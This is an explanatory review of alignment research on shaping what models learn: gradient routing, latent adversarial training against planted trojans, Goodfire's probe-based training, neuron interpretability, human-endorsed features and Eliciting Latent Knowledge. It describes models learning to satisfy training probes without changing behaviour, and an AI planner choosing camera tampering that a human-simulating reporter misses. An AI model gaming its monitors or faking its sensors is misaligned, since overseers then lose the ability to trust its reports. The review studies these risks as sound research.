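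### Sending updates to chosen parts of a network

Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, does not require anyone to find a direction. Developers decide in advance which part of the network will learn from which examples. For an activation a and a mask m, the network computes

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. Since x always equals a, the mask leaves the output unchanged. It only determines which parts of the network the example can update. Afterwards, developers can delete the part that learned the unwanted behaviour.

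Cloud and colleagues tested this on a case of goal ambiguity. An agent on a five-by-five grid was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished the two only on supervised squares, and the agent could see which squares those were. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts on supervised squares and to head for nearby ghosts elsewhere.

The gradient routing agent had two modules. Supervised episodes ending at the diamond updated one module, and those ending at the ghost updated the other. Unsupervised episodes updated the network normally. The researchers then used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares supervised, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much supervision.

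Labelling a few examples can be enough because related learning tends to collect in the same part of a network. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's activations, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption and propose that once a part of the network has learned something useful, it also helps with related examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

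Routing can greatly damage a model's other abilities. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed twenty words related to virology to one region and then deleted that region. The model's loss rose by 1.69 on a collection of sensitive biology texts, but by 1.94 on ordinary text. A short round of further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model was then retrained on two of the biology texts, its loss remained above its original level, by 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary text. Results also depended heavily on which examples the researchers routed, and where.

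Deleting a region of a model is meant to remove an ability rather than hide it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge.

### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training needs neither names nor labels for the unwanted feature. It applies adversarial training to a hidden layer. If f is the part of the network before that layer and g the part after it, training solves

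min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} L( g( f(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i )

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this training against faults that developers do not know about. Such a fault may appear only on rare inputs that nobody would think to try. Changing the model's activations directly may trigger the same internal process without the need to find such an input.

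They planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong output, and then trained the models further on clean data. For an image classifier, latent attacks gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under either trojans or 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. By their summary measure, latent attacks improved robustness to the unfamiliar attacks 68% more than attacks on the input did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%.

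Results for a language model that generates text were mixed. The researchers planted the same trojans in two experiments with different training data. Training with latent attacks removed the trojans better in one experiment. In the other, training with attacks on the word embeddings, which are the model's first internal representation of its input, worked better. Some settings of both methods made the trojans more entrenched.

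The limit ε is also harder to justify here. For pictures, a small change in pixel values is roughly one that people can't see. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a change of a given size in a hidden layer has no clear meaning, and that they know of no principled way to choose the limit. The method may therefore discourage features that people would endorse, and nobody can tell from the limit which ones.

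### Goodfire's proposal to choose what each example teaches

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire proposed making such interventions a normal part of training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes "intentional design", which means breaking each training update into named parts and then deciding which of them the model should learn.

The essay's example is a text that solves a maths problem in pirate speech. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths and also make it talk like a pirate. To see what one text would teach, Goodfire compares the gradient with the direction d_i of each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

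a_i = average over positions t of z_i(t)·⟨d_i, ∇L(t)⟩

Here z_i(t) is the feature's activity at position t, and ∇L(t) is the gradient of the loss at that position. The features with the largest contributions included some for pirate speech, but also some for phrases beginning with "So" and for encouraging language.

Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient eventually fails if fitting the data requires the concept, because the model finds another way to express it. Suppose the activations contain a concept at full strength along one direction and at a tenth of that strength along another. If training can't use the first direction, a later layer can multiply the second by ten and recover the concept exactly.

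This is consistent with the tenfold reduction from concept ablation. A model can learn to give bad legal advice without becoming malicious in general, so it can still fit the data when malice is ablated. But it cannot fit texts written entirely in pirate speech without learning pirate speech, so training keeps rewarding any substitute for the ablated concept. Preventative steering avoids this problem by supplying the concept during training. The same reasoning may explain why concept ablation worked less well in tests by Riché and colleagues, where the training answers often displayed the unwanted trait.

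Goodfire concludes that methods should not "fight" gradient descent, and lists preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among its inspirations. It says that some algorithms can separate the maths from the pirate speech, but does not name them.

The essay's main practical example is Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, which aims to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, detects hallucinations and provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The essay reports that this removed hallucinations well and kept working over billions of tokens of training. It gives no figures for how much hallucinations fell or whether the model lost other abilities, so it is weak evidence about the trade-off.

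### Whether training spoils the tools

The main objection to intentional design is that an interpretability tool may become unreliable once developers train against it. If a probe supplies part of the training signal, the model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour. A good result from that probe would then be weak evidence that the behaviour had changed. This would also undermine the plan of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models.

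Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method have this problem. In the hallucination work, the probe read a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change the activations the probe relied on. Goodfire reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This result is encouraging but covers only one behaviour.

In response to the wider objection, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs fast tools, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent features. Tools that share an assumption can also share the resulting errors, as ensembles of reward models did, in which case a separate test would miss the damage done in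 training.

### Whether internal units have one meaning

All methods that rely on names assume that a named direction carries little besides what its name suggests. Researchers doubted for several years that this was true of individual neurons, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

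In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputed that view. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of the units in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures grew step by step from one concept. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

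That second condition matters for restricting features. Someone studying how the neuron developed could reasonably treat "do it yourself" as an extension of "diy", but a developer might want to exclude one and keep the other.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have mixed roles. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

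*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, reports similar results. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once. The same neuron can still serve different purposes at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so blocking it to suppress one would also affect the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those represented related concepts.

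A convincing name is not enough to show that a unit means what people think it means. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Riché and colleagues tested their adapters in a similar way and found that an adapter's content mattered. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and one that carried an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait less than the correct one did.

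Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there might be too many to review. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in one part of a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures do not refute the 90% estimate, which concerns meaning, but people could not approve or reject that many units for every word. Goodfire envisages leaving the choice to a language model that follows written principles, so people would endorse the principles instead of the features.

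## Arguments for and against human-endorsed features as the target

Masks, concept bottlenecks and, less directly, adversarial training are all based on the assumption that a model should use features people recognise and accept. Some researchers think restricting models this way gives up too much, and others think capable learners will arrive at human-like concepts without it.

### The case for restriction

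The argument for restricting features has three premises:

1. People express the goals they intend in human concepts.
2. Rules and goals built on other features can match the intended one throughout training and depart from it later.
3. Excluding those features costs only some accuracy.

A developer who accepts all three, and who can't inspect every rule a model might learn, has good reason to give up the accuracy.

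Ilyas and colleagues make the best-known case for human-endorsed features. Ordinary training doesn't favor features that people can see, so they conclude that developers must build "human priors", or preferences for certain features, into training to get robust and interpretable models. They also argue that if a model uses features people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, because simplifying the explanation only hides those features. The restriction therefore has to happen in training.

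This argument is about how to get robustness and interpretability, so it has little force where nobody needs either. For example, if a laboratory tests every compound that a model suggests, the chemists don't need to know why the model suggested it.

### Whose concepts, and for how long

People seem almost by definition to express their goals in human concepts, but those concepts must also be shared and fairly stable to serve as a training target. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) measured how far people share their concepts of everyday things. Participants saw three pictures and chose the odd one out, a task where random guessing would produce 33% agreement. Agreement was 89.2% when two pictures came from one class and the third from another, but only 65.9% when all three came from the same category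 and 61.9% when they came from broadly different categories.

People therefore agree quite well about which things are of the same kind, but much less about how different kinds relate. This makes "cow" a more consistent target than "similar to a cow". People probably agree even less about goals such as fairness, judging by the survey on bail decisions.

Human concepts also change. People once counted whales as fish, and a classifier restricted to the features they endorsed then would have preserved the mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements contain contradictions and vary between individuals and cultures, so a technical system perhaps should not match them perfectly.

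None of this refutes the premise, because a goal can be expressed in one group's concepts. But someone has to choose the group, and a restriction applied in training fixes that choice until somebody retrains the model.

### Unwanted goals made of approved features

Rules built on endorsed features can depart from the intended rule, just as rules built on unendorsed features can. The agent that ran past the coin used only visible features, and people can easily understand the goal of getting a high score from a grader.

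Restricting a learner to endorsed features can still leave many unintended rules that fit the training data. Suppose five endorsed features and one invisible feature, each with two values, always agree in training. Then 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion, rules fit the data. Banning the invisible feature removes all but about one in every four billion of them, but that still leaves 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the developer intended only one.

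The case for restriction therefore needs a stronger premise, either that rules built on unendorsed features fail more often or that their failures are harder to notice. The evidence for the first is mixed, because non-robust features fail under adversarial attack but still predicted the label on newly collected pictures. The second is plausible for features that people cannot see.

### Whether the cost stays small

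Researchers have mainly used standard image benchmarks to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. People do these tasks well and supplied the labels, so the features people can see already contain nearly all the information needed. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks where learners find things that people miss.

Suppose the features doctors endorse allow at most 90% accuracy in some diagnosis. An unrestricted model with 92% accuracy would make 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 patients than the best restricted model, and a later one with 99% accuracy would make 90 fewer. The restriction would then lead to more than four times as many extra mistakes, even though the restricted model is no worse than before.

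At least on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has so far narrowed rather than widened as robust networks have grown larger. But people also classify those pictures well, so a stronger learner has little left to discover.

### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction can set out their argument in the same way:

1. Some predictive features are real and useful even though people lack them.
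2. A learner confined to human-endorsed features cannot use them, so its developers give up discoveries.
3. Developers who accept no such limit will build better systems, which will displace the confined ones.

The relabelling experiments give limited support to the first premise, because the invisible patterns only helped networks classify animals and vehicles that people recognise anyway. Chess is a better test because people have studied it for centuries, each game has a clear result, and machines play it better than any person.

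*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find chess concepts that people lack and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers first compared its internal activations on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations from its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from the human games spanned 7,857, so at least 412 directions appeared only in AlphaZero's games. This shows that human play rarely or never produces certain patterns of activation, though people might still understand them.

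To find a single concept, Schut and colleagues used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero searches before it moves. They compared the line of play it preferred with a line it rejected, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected line, and v is the direction that represents the concept. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. (The inequality needs some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.)

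Most of these directions were not worth teaching, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.
2. They taught each concept to an early version that rarely chose the same moves as the final one, and kept only concepts that it could learn from examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
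3. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would survive the last two steps. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

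| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with that mix of gains and losses it must be at least 0.3. The gain is therefore under three standard errors from zero instead of seven.

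The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the study a proof of concept. Their test on networks did include such a comparison, and networks that studied a concept's examples improved much more than networks that studied random positions. The concept-trained networks also improved on random positions, so the examples taught something general as well.

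### What was new about the chess concepts

After studying one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The pawn advance weakens Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced.

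Grandmasters already recognise weak pawns, exposed kings and queen sacrifices. Schut and colleagues say that only their combination in these positions was new. A restriction to human-endorsed features would therefore exclude the concept if people had to approve the whole rule. If they only had to approve the individual features, the learner could still combine them in ways nobody has thought of. The study is good evidence that a machine can learn useful things that the best players don't know, but it does not show that this knowledge depends on features people can't perceive.

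Medicine may be different, because a scan or a blood sample can contain patterns that no doctor has noticed. Goodfire cites the AlphaZero study and its own research on Alzheimer's disease as examples of learning from a model.

Chess also provides some evidence that a system built on human features can outperform people by a wide margin and still fall behind less restricted competitors. The early engines relied on human chess knowledge and surpassed the best players through sheer computation. Neural networks that learned by themselves then brought rapid further improvement.

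A restricted model's weaker performance matters less in some fields than in others. A chess engine is valued only for its strength, whereas a hospital may prefer a slightly less accurate model if doctors can check the reasons for its predictions. Goodfire rejects hard-wiring human preconceptions into models and suggests choosing a looser or tighter filter depending on how well people understand the field. In poorly understood fields, a model has the most to discover, which favors a loose filter, but people are also least likely to notice that the model has learned the wrong rule.

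### Whether people can learn what machines find

Defenders of the restriction can reply that the set of endorsed features isn't fixed. If people can learn a machine's concepts, they can add those concepts to the set, so the restriction only delays their use.

The grandmasters' results make this reply credible, but AlphaZero could discover its concepts because nobody had confined it to human ones. The possibility of teaching people such concepts therefore supports restricting the systems that make decisions while leaving some research systems unrestricted.

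Experts may also learn new concepts too slowly. Four of the best players in the world studied 13 concepts in total, and the researchers had already discarded every concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples. If machines find concepts faster than experts can learn them, the gap between machines and experts will widen even though each concept is teachable.

People can learn to use a concept without endorsing it. A grandmaster can test a strange plan by playing it out and soon see whether it works. But where results take years, people might learn to predict a model's answers without ever having a reason to accept them. Schut and colleagues also found the chess concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and expect that other fields may need new language.

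### The view that learners converge on human concepts

Both arguments rest on the assumption that an unrestricted learner will use many features that people don't. The natural abstraction hypothesis contradicts this. As Wentworth (2021) states it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the physical world contains subsystems whose influence on distant things can be summarized briefly. A cow consists of trillions of cells, but someone across the field needs to know only a few facts about it, such as where it is and which way it is walking. If most human concepts are summaries of this kind, many different learners should find the same ones.

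Philosophers have a similar idea about natural kinds. According to the realist position in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, categories such as "water" and "dog", unlike "round and green things", are useful because they track real groupings and so support sound inferences.

Wentworth thinks the hypothesis, if true, would greatly simplify aligning AI with human aims. It would at least make a model more likely to have the concepts people use to express their goals. But it would not determine which of those concepts the model uses for a given task. Cows and pastures are both natural abstractions, so a learner with only natural concepts could still identify cows by the pasture behind them. Moreover, Wentworth's claim is about the things people care about, and a model can represent those things without having them as goals.

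### How far networks agree with each other

Researchers have mostly tested a related claim about neural networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks are biased toward simple solutions. However, the bias toward simple solutions also leads networks to learn shortcuts.

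To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the pictures that the vision model placed nearest and the captions that the language model placed nearest, and measured the overlap:

s = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01 at any one pair of layers. The agreement is well above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

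Their theory describes what an ideal learner of one common type would converge on. The similarity it gives to two things a and b is, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log( P(a | b) / P(a) )

which is high when they occur together more often than chance predicts. Suppose cows appear in 1% of all photographs and in 4% of those that show grass. Then K is log 4, or about 1.4, and the ideal representation puts cows near grass. Converging on the statistics of the world therefore doesn't remove spurious features and may build them in. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that high similarity scores could reflect shared spurious correlations instead of a shared grasp of reality.

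The trend is also in dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with network width even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

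The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 under one standard measure, which compares all the similarities within each model, but stayed near 0.85 under neighbour overlap. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise reports that convergence weakens under tests that require closer agreement on distances, but finds that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

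Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the correction may have gone too far. They say the trend disappeared partly because the correction was applied to the best match over all layers. When they instead compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the networks, agreement by the same measure still rose with language model size. They therefore regard convergence on overall structure as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

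### How far networks agree with people

Networks could learn the same features as one another without learning the ones people use, but some evidence connects the two. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared vision networks with brain scans and found that the dimensions the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brains. Keeping fewer than ten of these dimensions per network hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

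AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. Together with the later study of grandmasters, this suggests that a strong learner finds much of what people know and then goes beyond it.

Developers may also cause some of the convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that a system built for one narrow task may do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality.

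Muttenthaler and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against convergence in vision. Ordinary vision models matched people's odd-one-out choices between 36.1% and 57.4% of the time when the pictures came from broadly different categories. The lowest figure is barely above the 33% expected from guessing. One model represented lizards as close to plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of Google's leading multimodal models at the time, matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models, so more general training had not closed the gap.

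*MAME* (2026) found that people and vision models agreed well on high-level features but processed low-level ones differently. One would expect patterns that people can't see to be among these low-level differences.

### Training vision models on human similarity judgements

If convergence doesn't happen by itself, developers can push for it. Muttenthaler and colleagues did so in four steps:

1. They took a large vision model and fitted a transformation of its features, x′ = Wx + b, so that its odd-one-out choices matched human ones. The data were 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The fit also reproduced how divided people were likely to be.
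2. They used the transformed features to sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. They recorded how likely the transformed model was to choose each photograph as the odd one out.
4. They fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

On the broad comparisons, the fine-tuned models matched people's choices 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, while people agreed with each other 61.9% of the time. The models could score higher because they were predicting the majority's answer, and individuals often depart from it.

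The models also became more useful for other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave four models one labelled example per class on ten image collections, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. All the models improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

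These gains contradict the idea that human structure always reduces accuracy, but they support restriction less than they appear to. The method adds human structure to a model's features without forbidding anything, so the model may still use patterns that people can't see. The tests also gave only a single example per class, and any correct constraint should help most when labels are scarce. Finally, the tests mostly used categories that people had defined. Human judgements of similarity are a good guide to such categories but might not help predict which proteins bind to each other.

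### Observations that would separate the views

The disagreements come down to a few questions that experiments could address.

| Point in dispute | Test | Result that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Do unendorsed features fail more often when conditions change? | Compare restricted and unrestricted models at new hospitals, using biopsies as labels | A larger drop for the unrestricted models favours restriction |
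| Does the cost grow as learners improve? | Compare the same pair of designs at several sizes, on tasks that people do badly | A widening gap counts against restriction |
| Can people keep up by learning? | Repeat the chess study with a comparison group and with concepts from ever stronger versions | A falling share of learned concepts weakens the reply from teaching |
| Do capable learners converge on human concepts? | Give the odd-one-out test to successive models that never trained on human judgements | A steady rise towards human agreement favours convergence |

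The first two tests need labels that don't come from human judgement. If doctors label the scans by eye, a model that correctly detects something they missed will be marked wrong.

Strong convergence would make the dispute between the other two views less important. Restriction would then exclude few useful features, but it would also achieve little, because the remaining unwanted rules and goals would be made of concepts that people already have.

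## Limiting what a system aims at without limiting what it knows

A developer could let a system predict with any useful feature and require only that its goal be stated in concepts people endorse. Both sides of the dispute over restriction usually assume instead that a system predicts and chooses with the same features.

Such a system has two parts. A world model M estimates what will follow from each action, and a goal U assigns a value to each outcome, described in endorsed concepts c. Given an input x, the system picks the action a with the highest

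Σ_c P_M(c | x, a)·U(c)

In the earlier medical example, the features doctors endorse allowed 90% accuracy, and an unrestricted model reached 99%. If the goal is to treat patients who have the disease and leave the others alone, the two-part system keeps the 99% accuracy, and its goal is still defined only in terms of disease and treatment. A pattern in the scan that no doctor can see affects the system's predictions but not its goal.

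This avoids most of the accuracy loss but gives up some of the benefits of restriction. The world model may still rely on non-robust features, so an attacker can mislead it with a small change to the scan. Doctors also can't check its reasons. The example is a favourable one, because a biopsy shows whether the patient has the disease, and many things people care about have no such test.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

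Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. In statistical terms, these things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People also care about the actual state of these things, not their estimate of it.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may learn that people want genocides kept out of the news.

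Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences themselves. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's model. Watching what people do isn't enough either. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, but their choices won't reveal this hope if none of them affect the friend.

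A goal built from such concepts has to be attached to something in the AI's world model, which may contain nothing suitable. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will predict badly, but a better model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts correspond to, and what it means for a concept to correspond to a thing.

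Ghosts are an extreme case. Wentworth expects "tree" to have a counterpart in almost any good model, since examining one tree helps predict others, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would extend this to many more concepts. But even if a counterpart exists somewhere among a network's activations, researchers still have to find it.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the difficulty into a concrete training problem. In its example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. The AI's predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict the video the camera would record if the AI followed a given plan. People judge such videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI searches for the plan whose predicted video this model rates highest.

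Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The predictor must somehow represent this tampering to predict the resulting video correctly. So the developers attach a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

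Two different reporters fit that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the video and the plan to predict what a person would conclude from them.

| Situation | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
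|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft (training) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering (training) | Diamond on an obvious screen | No | No |
| Perfect tampering (later) | Diamond | No | Yes |

Human mistakes in the training labels make the simulator more likely, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up giving the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, training that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. The proof assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so the problem arises even without Wentworth's ghosts. The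 proof doesn't rule out methods that do prefer some of these agents over others, for instance by inspecting their internals.

Even a rare disagreement between the reporters matters when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 would tamper with the camera undetectably. A test of 1,000 random plans has only about a 10% chance of including one. A planner that uses the human simulator as its reporter and considers 100,000 plans will almost certainly come across several, and it will choose one if the faked video looks slightly better than the real ones.

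### What the division settles

Each outcome can be described by three facts: whether the diamond is in the vault, whether the video shows it there, and whether the guard is unharmed. In training, the first two always agree, so the system sees only four of the eight possible outcomes. If it learns from rewards which outcomes are good, the rewards don't determine whether the other four are good, so 2⁴ = 16 goals are consistent with training.

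If the developers write the goal themselves, as "the diamond is in the vault and the guard is unharmed", and the system can reliably tell whether the guard is unharmed, then every outcome with an injured guard is bad, however the system reads "the diamond is in the vault". Its reading matters only for the two outcomes where the guard is unharmed and the diamond is either in the vault or on the video, but not both. That leaves four possible goals, in which "in the vault" refers to the actual diamond, the video, both together, or either one.

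Writing the goal has therefore settled how the concepts combine, but not what one of them refers to. One label would rule out the two dangerous readings, "the video" and "either one", but it would have to be for an outcome in which the diamond is gone and the video still shows it. Such an outcome is much harder to label than a cow on sand, and if the tampering is good enough, nobody can label it correctly.

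The translation may not need to cover many concepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a usable goal could rest on mundane questions, such as whether people are alive and healthy, if people leave harder questions to their future selves. They would also accept sensible answers about mistaken concepts. For example, ten guests might fall ill after a party, and someone who believes in miasma (bad air) might ask whether it was present. The reporter can answer yes if an infection caused the illness, because an infection produces the pattern that "miasma" was meant to explain, but it should answer no if a guest poisoned the others.

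### Ways to favour the direct translator

Because both reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues looked for other differences between them. They tested each idea by searching for any plausible case where it would fail.

One way to favour the translator over the human simulator is to penalise complexity, but this may fail when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but the dictionary may grow with the predictor. If the simulator takes ten million numbers to specify and the translator takes one for every thousand parts of the predictor, the penalty favours the simulator once the predictor has more than ten billion parts. Penalising computation time has a similar problem, although the translator can save time by reusing the predictor's work.

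Another idea is to penalise a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. It computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video should incur a larger penalty than one that looks for the diamond. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether it will be. A reporter that simulates human judgement can therefore answer earlier than one that looks for the diamond, so the penalty favours the simulator.

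Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across situations. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, the developers have reason to suspect that it is a simulator. But a simulator could also learn which answers look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give the translator a large advantage.

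The Alignment Research Center then invited others to try. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes for getting past the counterexamples known at the time. One proposal would have required similar answers in similar situations. In a series of thefts where a screen goes up in front of the camera faster each time, until it appears between two frames, the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has hardly changed. The objection is that a predictor may store similar facts in very different ways, or opposite facts in similar ways, just as two sentences with opposite meanings may differ only by the word "not".

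Several proposals trained many reporters. Choosing those that agree with one another helps only if some are already honest, and reporters that simulate people may agree just as well. Giving each reporter a random part of the predictor's activations could produce more variety, but if simulating people takes far fewer activations than finding the truth, nearly every part that permits honest answers will also permit simulation. A method like DivDis might produce an ensemble with both honest and simulating reporters, but the developer would then need to label a case where they disagree, and that case is again the undetectable theft.

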